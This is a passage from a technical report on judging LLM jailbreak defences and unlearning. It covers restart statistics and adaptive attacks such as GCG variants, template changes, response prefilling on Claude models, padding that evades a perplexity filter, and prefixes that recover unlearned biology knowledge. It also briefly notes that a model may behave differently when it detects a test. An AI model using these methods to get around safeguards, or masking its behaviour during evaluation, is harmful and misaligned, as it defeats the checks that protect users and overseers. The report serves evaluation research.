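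Evaluators of image classifiers came to expect tests of a defence to include both random restarts and adaptive attacks. Restarts help when a search stalls because of an unlucky starting point. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence, which helps when the defence misleads the search from every starting point. GCG is a fixed attack because it doesn't use such knowledge, and running it with a hundred seeds doesn't make it adaptive.

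According to Beyer and colleagues, lasting progress came from adaptive attacks with a consistent loss, meaning that a lower loss guarantees a higher success rate. GCG's loss lacks this guarantee, so a failed GCG run is hard to interpret even when the loss fell steadily.

### What a run of failures rules out

The 95% upper bound on a request's success probability p is the value at which k independent restarts would all fail only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ᵏ equal to 0.05 gives

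upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Failed restarts on one request | Upper bound on the success probability | Forward passes with default GCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 256,000 |
| 5 | 45% | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 20 | 14% | 5.1 million |
| 59 | 5% | 15.1 million |
| 299 | 1% | 76.5 million |

After five failed restarts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success probability is still 45%. If the true probability were that high, an attacker with ten restarts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failed restarts. Few GCG evaluations have enough compute for that many, but 59 Best-of-N attempts take little compute.

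The calculation is valid only if the evaluator counts independent tries. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of an expert who completes one trial by sending a hundred prompts, each based on the previous response. Similarly, an unsuccessful GCG run with 500 steps or TAP tree with 400 queries counts as one failure. Kaur considers counting dependent attempts as separate trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such bounds in their own favour.

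The bound also applies only to the attack as the evaluator ran it. If every restart used a 20-token suffix, 59 failures don't bound the success rate of 100-token suffixes.

### No successes on a whole test set

Suppose an attack fails in all five restarts on each of 100 requests. Those 500 failures give an upper bound of 0.6% on the average success probability per restart, but the bound for any single request, including the weakest, is still 45% because each was tried only five times. If one request had a success probability of 40% and the others had zero, the average would be only 0.4%, and the whole evaluation would still record no successes 8% of the time. An attacker targeting that one request would succeed within ten restarts 99% of the time.

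For a claim about similar requests outside the test set, the number of requests tested matters more than the number of restarts. If an attack failed on all 100 randomly chosen requests with five restarts each, it might still succeed on up to 3% of similar requests with the same number of restarts. Kaur calculates that if a model gave no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses would be 0.57%, or one prompt in 174. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would produce this result 59% of the time.

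These figures assume independent prompts. For a benchmark with groups of similar prompts, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to roughly 2%. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark, and attackers may write very different ones.

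Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response. This is compatible with the asymmetry between successes and failures because the argument concerns how often harm occurs. It compares two possible harm rates, 1% and 0.5%, on 520 prompts. A clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful response also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five. On whether the model can produce a particular harmful response at all, Kaur agrees that a reproduced example is strong evidence and a clean result is almost none.

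### A defence that made the search longer

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided judge errors by using a trivial definition of harm, under which a response is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They trained three 7-billion-parameter chat models to avoid the word, using pairs of responses, one with the word and one without. On 285 test questions that mentioned purple, all three models avoided the word every time.

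The researchers then used GCG to find suffixes that made the models begin their responses with "Purple". With these suffixes, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers trained the models further on prompts with GCG suffixes attached. The new models withstood every suffix in a separate test set, but those suffixes came from searches against the earlier models. When the researchers ran GCG against the new models directly, the share of safe responses fell to between 0% and 9%.

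The table shows the suffix length and number of search steps that they used for each successful attack.

| Model | No defence | Trained to avoid the word | Trained further on GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps, hand-picked initial suffix | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, no chat template |

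On Llama-IT, the final attack used 23 times as many steps as the attack on the undefended model, and its suffix was 15 times as long. An evaluator who gave every model 20 tokens and 100 steps would probably have concluded that the defence worked. But the extra training didn't always make the search longer. On Vicuna, the final attack used half as many steps as the one before it, although one figure is for the single best suffix and the other is an average over 30.

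Kim and colleagues write that shorter searches could also succeed, but are less likely to. They don't say how much less likely, so it isn't clear how many short restarts would have matched one long run. One suffix took an average of 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so 59 restarts of that length would take about 700 hours.

Llama-2-chat resisted longest. With its chat template in place, the researchers got no closer than the word in odd capitals, which their definition doesn't count. The search succeeded only after they removed the template. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove it, but a user of a hosted chatbot usually can't, so whether the defence held depends on which attacker the evaluator is considering.

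Another experiment shows why restarts alone may never be enough to test a defence. Kim and colleagues added a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. GCG suffixes look like random characters, and the filter caught all of them. More seeds would have produced more suffixes of the same kind, and the success curve would have stayed at zero. The researchers then put a passage of ordinary prose before the suffix. Perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so it fell below the filter's threshold. The share of safe responses dropped from 100% to between 0% and 24%, depending on the model.

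For this artificial problem, one defence is secure by design and needs no such testing. A program can check each response for the word and withhold any that contains it, and no prompt can get around the check. Nobody has an equally exact test for harmful content, so evaluators of real defences still depend on attacks.

### Restarts or a better attack

R2D2 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically against GCG. In the HarmBench comparison, GCG succeeded on 6% of requests to R2D2, compared with 70% for Mistral-7B. But PAIR and TAP, which both use an attacker model, succeeded on 48% and 61% of requests to R2D2. Beyer and colleagues explain that R2D2's developers trained it with knowledge of the target strings GCG would use. This protection carried over fairly well to other attacks that optimise for those strings, but not to PAIR, which relies on them much less.

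Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the model with a handwritten template and a random search, which needs no gradients. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens of a 25-token suffix at a time and keeps the change if it makes the desired first word of the response more likely. They allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts for each of 50 requests.

| Attack on R2D2 | Requests broken |
|---|---|
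| Standard template alone | 8% |
| Standard template, random search and a suffix from an easier request | 12% |
| New template alone | 90% |
| New template and random search | 100% |

The new template gives the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate. Changing the template raised the success rate by 82 percentage points without any search. Random search, including any restarts, then added 10 points, or five more successful requests. With the standard template, the search and a better starting suffix had added only two. The 100% result is therefore mostly evidence of a better attack. An evaluator who had kept restarting the search with the standard template would probably have judged R2D2 to be robust.

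Restarts matter more in other cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Llama-2-7B that persuades the model with rewritten requests. Its success rate was 92% with ten restarts but only 46% with one. Their own search on the same model succeeded on 50% of requests when it started from the default suffix, and on 100%, with one run per request, when it started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

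One research team found that its existing attack failed on Llama-2-7B when the model was protected by SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters the prompt. The team concluded that SmoothLLM would require a new attack, and left open whether the defence was robust. More recently, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

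### A curve that stays at zero

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a clear example on Anthropic's models of a flat curve that didn't mean robustness. Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers could not run their search on these models. Instead, they sent each Claude model a suffix they had found on GPT-4, up to 100 times per request at a temperature of one. They call these repetitions restarts, but this report calls them attempts because the search does not run again.

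They also tried prefilling, which uses an option that let customers write the beginning of the model's response. The table gives the share of 50 requests for which the jailbreak succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

| Target model | GPT-4 suffix, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Prefilling, 1 attempt | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 68% | 90% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
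| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 64% |

On Claude 3 Opus, 100 failures give an upper bound of 3% on the success probability for each request. That bound was correct for the GPT-4 suffix, but a different attack, prefilling, succeeded on 38 of the 50 requests at the first attempt. The results for Claude 2.1 are less certain, because about 20% of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as successes were false positives. Some of them only repeated the empty outline from the prompt.

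Attackers can prefill a model's response only if the provider allows it. If Anthropic had removed prefilling, the first attack's zero success rate would have been more relevant, although other attacks might still have worked. Anyone reporting that a defence held should therefore specify which interface features the attacker could use.

### Whether the attack could have found a weakness

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack would probably have succeeded on a weak model. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that one complete run succeeds if the model is weak, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptably safe. After n failed runs, the odds that the model is weak change by the factor

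[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, a single failure divides the odds by nine. If q₀ is 85% instead, five failures divide them by only 7.6, and if q₀ equals q₁, failures have no effect. So a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. These values are invented, but R2D2 gives a rough real value for q₁, because the other attacks showed that it was weak and GCG succeeded on about 6% of requests. With q₁ at 6% and q₀ at zero, one failure lowers the odds by just 6%, and five lower them by about a quarter.

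To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs to try the attack on a positive control, a model with a known weakness. The undefended version of the model is the obvious choice. If the attack fails there too, the code is probably faulty or the budget too small. But success on the undefended model doesn't show that the attack can find weaknesses in the defended one. An evaluator couldn't have told from GCG's results on Mistral-7B that GCG was the wrong test for R2D2.

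A model with the same defence and a planted weakness would be a better control. In a 2024 competition on finding hidden triggers, the organisers trained five versions of Llama-2-7B so that a secret suffix made each one comply with harmful requests, and contestants tried to recover the suffixes. A reward model scored the responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues won the competition with a random search over a shortlist of likely tokens. On four models, their suffixes scored within one point of the true suffixes. On the fifth, the average score was 2.78 without a suffix, −6.30 with theirs and −11.96 with the true one. The winning search had therefore achieved only about 60% of the drop that the true suffix produced, and nobody could have known this without the true suffix.

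The equivalent for a jailbreak defence is harder to build. A planted trigger may be easier or harder to find than an accidental weakness, and Kaur notes that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. If the measured q₁ is too high as a result, a failed attack is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Repeated attempts in official reports

Governments have begun to test attacks more than once. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, ran experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. It concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, because new weaknesses can appear in systems that resist known attacks. It also concluded that repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

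A later public competition applied both ideas on a large scale. According to NIST, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Each model therefore had a weakness, but the results don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because participants could adapt their attacks and their success rate depended on their skill and persistence.

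Developers' reports can leave the success rate for a single attempt unclear even when the developers sampled several responses to each prompt. Kaur examines an early example, the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total. For four of the prompts, a scoring system rated at least one response as more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the total number of responses rated this way. Readers can therefore calculate an ASR@5 of about 1.2%, but not the ASR@1, which is the rate a user with one attempt would face.

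In a preliminary review of nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and attempts. None of the reports described how strongly the outcomes depended on one another. A developer could fix much of this by publishing the number of successes for each prompt, from which readers could calculate the success rate for any number of attempts from one to five.

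### The case for a small fixed budget

Large adaptive evaluations have practical drawbacks. Beyer and colleagues generally favour larger tests, but acknowledge that requiring them would exclude researchers with little computing power. Small tests also give quick feedback during development, and they are often enough when the effect is large. With R2D2, for example, 50 requests are easily enough to distinguish 12% from 100%.

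A fixed attack is also better for comparing models. Andriushchenko and colleagues tailored their attacks to each model and reached a 100% success rate on most of them, so the results cannot be used to rank those models. They also put more work into some attacks than others. If every model faces the same attack with the same budget, differences in the results are easier to attribute to the models, although the attack may suit one model better than another. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend standard attacks for a quick test, adaptive attacks for a thorough test, and human testers for the most thorough test.

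A defence that withstands ten attempts but fails after 10,000 may still stop most misuse of a hosted model, because the provider can restrict queries. It protects an open-weight model much less, because nobody can limit how often an attacker runs it.

Even a modest test can be informative about common kinds of harm. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a harmful response. If the harm rate is one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 prompts to bring the chance that low. A test with a small fixed budget is therefore reasonable for comparing models or showing that a defence makes a known attack harder, but it is weak evidence that no attack within an attacker's means works.

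### A stopping rule

An evaluator can't test every possible attack, but they can decide in advance when to stop restarting one attack and try another.

1. Write down the attacks, their settings and the maximum number of restarts. For GCG, include some runs with longer suffixes and more steps, because the defended model may need them.
2. Run each attack on the defended and undefended models with the same requests and the same budget. If it fails on the undefended model, fix the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence.
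3. Plot the share of requests broken against the number of restarts for both models. Continue while the defended model's curve is rising, up to the planned maximum.
4. Call the curve flat if a fixed number of further restarts, such as ten, breaks no new request. Then change the attack. The new version could use a different template, target string or initial suffix, or exploit a known feature of the defence.
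5. Stop when a confirmed success disproves the claim under test, or when the planned attacks run out.

Suppose after 20 restarts an attack has broken 85 of 100 requests on the undefended model and 12 on the defended one. All 12 successes came in the first ten restarts, so the curve is flat by the rule in step 4. The last ten restarts produced 880 failures on the 88 remaining requests, which gives an upper bound of 0.34% on their average success probability per restart. If every remaining request were at that bound, another 100 restarts could still break about 25 of them. Those restarts would take five times as much compute as the whole evaluation of the defended model.

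Running a changed attack is probably a better use of that computation. If it breaks 60 of the remaining requests, the first curve was flat because of the original attack. If neither it nor the other planned attacks break any more requests, the evaluator can report that the defence limited successes to 12 requests in 100 against the listed attacks, with 20 restarts of each.

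## Testing whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered

A model that has truly unlearned something should withstand every attack, because no prompt can recover knowledge the model no longer has. Developers therefore hope to see attacks fail, but an attack can also fail because its search was weak. Researchers have had this problem with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which seemed robust in early 2024 and broken by the end of that year. In a 2026 comparison, it was the most robust of five methods.

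### How the verdict on RMU changed

RMU's developers introduced it in March 2024 together with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. They ran GCG on one prompt per subject, and it had not succeeded after 2,500 steps. A single failed run is compatible with almost any success probability, and GCG later turned out to be the wrong attack for this test.

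In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues reported the opposite result in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* for a different target model, an RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They used the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the option letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. The original Zephyr answered 64.4% correctly and the RMU version 29.9%. Adding the same string of tokens before every question raised the RMU version's score to 53.9%, which restores about 70% of the lost accuracy.

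RMU trains a few early layers to produce noise when the model reads hazardous text. In one example, Łucki and colleagues found that the noise began at the first syllable of "virulence" and affected nearly all the later tokens. Ordinary GCG fails because it puts its suffix after the question. The model processes text from left to right, so the suffix can't change how the model processes the question. GCG also aims for a fixed opening to the response, which doesn't help here, since the model continued with gibberish even when the researchers supplied part of the correct answer.

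Their attack, which they call enhanced GCG, makes four main changes:

- It optimises a prefix of at least 100 tokens, so that the noise never starts.
- Its target is the text that the original model writes in response to the question, in place of a fixed opening.
- Its loss also measures how far the activations of the unlearned model are from those of the original model. For RMU it does this in the layers that the method altered and gives earlier tokens more weight.
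- It first finds a prefix for an easier prompt and then uses it as the starting point for harder ones.

These changes are tailored to how RMU works, so this is an adaptive attack. Restarting ordinary GCG with more seeds would probably not have found the same weakness. The attack needs the original model's activations, so it tests what remains in the weights, which may be more than an ordinary user could extract.

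### Which prefix the result describes

Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six questions and scored it on the whole set, including those six. This overlap can add at most half a percentage point to the accuracy. The choice of prefix matters more, because accuracy varied widely across the 24 prefixes they analysed that were optimised on the RMU model. They don't explain how they chose the prefix that produced the 53.9%.

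Even if they picked the best of 24 prefixes on the same questions used to measure the gain, luck explains little of it. An accuracy near 50% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points. If all 24 prefixes were equally good, the best would score about 2.7 points above its true accuracy by chance, but the gain was 24 points. The result is good evidence that such a prefix exists, but it doesn't show how often a new search would find one.

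Whether a prefix seems to work can also depend on the prompt format. One prefix gave an accuracy of 51.4% when the researchers used Zephyr's chat template and 31.2% when they didn't. An evaluator who tested this prefix only without the template would have discarded it.

Another team's attempt suggests that the attack is hard to reproduce. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) attacked the same published RMU weights with Łucki and colleagues' released code, but reached only 36.4%, which is 17.5 points lower. Several differences could explain the gap. Łucki and colleagues had dropped a loss term that favours fluent prefixes, but Diamant and colleagues kept it. Diamant and colleagues may also have used a different prompt format or set of search questions, or had less luck with the search. They ran the attack in two stages "to mitigate sensitivity to initialization",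 but they neither describe the stages nor report repeated runs, so their results can't show how much the starting prefix matters.

Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is far more robust than the other methods they tested. Other experiments by Łucki and colleagues contradict this for the Zephyr version. When they removed the direction that RMU adds to the activations, accuracy rose to 64.7%, as high as before unlearning. When they estimated this direction without the original model, accuracy still reached 52.5% to 54.6%. The knowledge was evidently still in the weights, and the 36.4% result reflects a weak search.

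They also altered the questions themselves, first by inserting stray characters at regular intervals. They tried 13 kinds of alteration and six spacings, and accuracy hardly changed. As with R2D2, switching to a different method worked better than varying the first one. When they altered the text only at the tokens whose activations showed RMU's noise, the RMU model's accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions.

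### A worst case that leaves out the plain question

Diamant and colleagues ran enhanced GCG, Crescendo, and Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) on each unlearned model and reported the highest accuracy from the three attacks as the worst case. DIA precedes the question with an invented conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to answer anything. The table gives some of their results on the biology questions. The unlearning method ELM trains a model to respond like a novice in the subject, while simNPO trains it away from the answers it should forget.

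| Target model | Plain question | Enhanced GCG | DIA | Crescendo | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, simNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 27.8% | 33.5% | 41.4% |

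The two Llama models perform equally poorly on plain questions, but their worst-case results differ by 32 points, which is a strong argument for testing unlearned models with attacks.

The last row can't be a true worst case, because the simNPO version of Zephyr answered 45.6% of the plain questions correctly, and an attacker can always ask the plain question. The reported maximum evidently covers only the three attacks. It also leaves out another experiment in the same paper, where putting ordinary biology questions and their answers before each test question raised the ELM model's accuracy to 55.8%, above its reported worst case. A worst case should include every way of asking that the evaluator has tried, including the plain question.

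Some of the low scores may come from attacks that broke the model's ability to answer. The simNPO version of Llama scored 24.67% under both DIA and Crescendo, and both it and the RMU version got the same score when example questions preceded the test question. A model that chose the same letter every time would produce one fixed score. Evaluators can check for this by counting how often the model chose each letter. If it nearly always chose the same one, its score doesn't show what it knows.

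There is a similar doubt about the RMU version of Llama. On 100 safe questions close to the hazardous topics, the original model scored 100% and the RMU version scored 26%, about the level of guessing. RMU training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 60% to 40%. The attacks may have failed because the hazardous knowledge is gone, but the training damaged much of the neighbouring knowledge too.

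### How a maximum rises by chance

Like the best of several seeds, the best of several attacks tends to score too high, even when every attack is useless. If a model guesses on all 1,273 questions, with new guesses under each attack, the best of three attacks would average about 26%, and the best of 24 about 27%. With only 100 questions, these figures would be 29% and 34%. An evaluator who compares the highest score with the 25% expected from guessing would wrongly conclude that an attack had recovered knowledge.

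The 28.1% for the RMU version of Llama is slightly too high for this explanation, since the best of three guessing runs would score that high only about 1.5% of the time. But a 3-point rise is small enough to come from a change in how the model chooses answer letters, so it is weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

Real differences between prefixes raise the maximum further, so comparing unlearning methods by their worst case is fair only if every method faced the same number of attacks and seeds. An attacker also needs some questions with known answers to identify the best prefix.

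### Whether the prefix supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that a long optimised prefix may put knowledge into the model instead of drawing it out. Zephyr has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token prefix can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four options takes two bits. They calculate that the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits, which would fit in the prefix. The theoretical minimum is lower, about 350 bits for an accuracy of 53.9%, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right.

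A prefix with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search by Łucki and colleagues used six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. It had no access to the other 1,267 questions, so it could not have stored their answers one by one. It could, however, have found a shortcut that works on many questions, such as preferring the longest or most technical option.

Experiments by Feng, Xu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are a real danger. They used TOFU, a data set of questions about 200 fictitious authors, and a model released before TOFU existed. They trained the model on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and it also did significantly better on questions about other authors, whom it could not have known. The questions must have shared patterns that revealed some of the answers.

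In a second experiment, the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix against this copy. Adding the prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that the prefix added knowledge to the model. But the gain is about 177 questions, far more than the seven used in the search, and the ordinary model already knew some of the material, so the prefix may have made it better at using what it knew. Testing the prefix on a model with no relevant knowledge would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

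The problem is easier to see with attacks that write readable prompts. Diamant and colleagues dropped PAIR from their comparison because its attacker model kept putting hints in its prompts. In one case, the introduction to a question about vaccine ingredients stated the answer. They could filter out direct statements like this, but not indirect clues.

Several controls can narrow down the explanation for a gain.

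| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Score the prefix on questions that the search never used | The prefix contains the answers |
| Run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge | The prefix gives hints or exploits shortcuts in the questions |
| Show the model the options without the question | The options alone give the answer away |
| Use text that nobody fitted to the questions | Optimisation put information into the prefix |
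| Ask for the answer in words as well as by letter | The gain is limited to choosing letters |

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) put Hindi filler text before the WMDP biology questions. This raised an ELM model's accuracy from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. No search had fitted the filler to the questions, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations also found the answers more often with the filler. Together with the Crescendo result in the table, this is strong evidence that ELM hides knowledge without removing it. The same filler had no comparable effect on RMU, but it is a single fixed prompt, and tests by Łucki and colleagues show that RMU needs a different kind of attack.

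The result also depends on which form of the answer is scored. Feng, Xu and colleagues report 53.9% for enhanced GCG when they score the model's most probable answer letter, but only 26.3% when they score the answer it writes out. Łucki and colleagues noticed that many of their prefixes made the RMU model write coherent, confident answers that were wrong, and that the prefixes with the highest accuracy did not always restore coherent text. Evaluators can use the letters to test whether any knowledge remains, provided that controls rule out shortcuts, but the written answers matter more for judging whether an attacker could get usable help.

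### A model that never had the knowledge

The second control in the table is the most informative and the hardest to arrange. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that being certain a model never learned a topic would require training it from scratch on data that provably exclude the topic, which is prohibitively expensive. They instead use TOFU's fictitious authors, about whom nothing was written before the benchmark. All ten models they tested scored 0% on questions about these authors.

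The control takes little extra work with TOFU. The evaluator trains one copy of a model on all the authors and then makes it unlearn some of them. The evaluator trains a second copy only on the authors the first should retain. If an attack extracts as many correct facts about the unlearned authors from the second copy as from the first, those facts came from guesses, hints or judge errors.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) came close to this design. They used four methods to make Llama-3.2-3B forget two fictitious authors, then had an attacker model write and revise prompts for 40 questions about them. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning. One of their standard measures compares each unlearned model with a copy never trained on the two authors, but they compare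 the attack results only with the model before unlearning. It is therefore unclear how often the attacks would have succeeded on a model that had never learned about the authors.

A considerable share of the recovered answers could be guesses. The researchers' example of a recovered fact is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the model correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him could guess this from his name. The leak count is also uncertain because the judge agreed with a human annotator on seven of ten responses, and two of its three errors were plausible but wrong answers that it counted as leaks. The 40 questions covered only two authors, so the results may also depend on which authors the researchers chose.

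### Repeated sampling and fine-tuning

WMDP scoring always takes the most probable letter, so repeating a question gives the same result. A deployed model samples its answers, so it can pass a test that takes one answer per question and still reveal a fact to someone who keeps asking. Evaluators can measure this with the ASR@k estimator by testing facts instead of requests and counting a correct statement of the fact as a success.

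Guessing greatly inflates this measure. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries, so the any-success rule is useless for multiple-choice questions. Open questions are better, but a model without the knowledge that names the right city in 2% of its answers still has an 87% chance of naming it at least once in 100 answers. Recovery is therefore better measured by how far the unlearned model's curve lies above that of a model that never had the knowledge, with the same number of answers per question.

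If 5 of 100 answers are correct and 30 give the same wrong answer, someone who doesn't know the fact will probably believe the wrong one. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the correct answer was the most common one. This matters less when the attacker can check each candidate, for example by trying a password.

Fine-tuning can also test for hidden knowledge, but it involves random choices, such as which examples to use and in what order. Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU version of Zephyr on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology without the hazardous material, and the model's accuracy rose to 61.6%. With five examples of the hazardous material, it reached 62.4%, which they describe as the best result. (Feng, Xu and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 62.4% to the retain set.) With so few examples, the choice of which to use could matter a great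 deal, but we can't tell how much from the best result alone. An evaluator should draw several sets of examples, report the mean as well as the best, and give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, because fine-tuning can also teach shortcuts.

### A crossed test with several seeds

The seed of the unlearning training matters as well as the seed of the attack. Łucki and colleagues' experiments with refusal training, which they used as a comparison for unlearning, hint at this. Two versions they trained without the chat template scored 45.9% and 26.2% on the plain biology questions in the same format. Other training settings may also have differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the seed alone.

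If the claim concerns one published model, its weights are fixed, and the evaluator needs only several attack seeds. A claim about an unlearning method also needs several unlearned models. A suitable test could work as follows:

1. Train several unlearned models with different seeds and otherwise identical settings. If possible, add a model that never had the knowledge.
2. Divide the questions into three sets, one for the search, one for choosing a prefix and one for the final scores. Keep questions about the same fact in the same set.
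3. Run the same attack with the same number of seeds against every model.
4. For each model, choose the prefix with the highest accuracy on the second set. Include the plain question, with no prefix, among the options.
5. Score all the prefixes on the third set. Report the mean over the attack seeds and the result for the chosen prefix, both for each model separately.

The table shows invented results for four unlearned models with five attack seeds each. The original model answers 65% of the questions in the third set correctly.

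| Model | Plain question | Accuracy with each attack seed | Mean | Chosen prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning seed 1 | 27% | 31%, 29%, 34%, 30%, 46% | 34% | 46% |
| Unlearning seed 2 | 26% | 30%, 28%, 33%, 29%, 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unlearning seed 3 | 28% | 49%, 52%, 44%, 51%, 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Unlearning seed 4 | 27% | 32%, 47%, 30%, 35%, 31% | 35% | 47% |
| Never had the knowledge | 25% | 26%, 29%, 27%, 31%, 27% | 28% | 29% |

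The four unlearned models score almost the same on the plain questions. The attack recovers much of the third model's knowledge with every seed, but it does so for the first and fourth models with only one seed in five. An evaluator who ran a single attack seed would miss the first model's weakness four times out of five. An evaluator who tested only the second model would find a mean of 30%, close to the ignorant model's 28%, and might conclude that the method removes knowledge. Running more attack seeds against the second model would not show how well the attack works on models produced with other unlearning seeds.

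The mean over all 20 runs is 37%. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95% interval of 33% to 42%. But the five attacks on each model share that model's weaknesses, so the interval has to be calculated from the four model means, which gives 23% to 51%. As in the earlier split of the variance, only more unlearned models would narrow it much.

The highest result for a chosen prefix is 52%. The ignorant model reached 29% after the same selection, so hints and shortcuts can explain only a small part of the rise. On this measure, the attack recovered about 64% of the gap between the ignorant model and the original. The 54% in the third row shouldn't replace the 52%, because the evaluator would have to pick it after seeing the final scores.

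If a developer chooses to release the second model based on these results, its low scores are partly a result of selection, just as the best of several attack seeds looks better than it is. Before claiming that this model has lost the knowledge, the developer should attack it again with new seeds and at least one different kind of attack.
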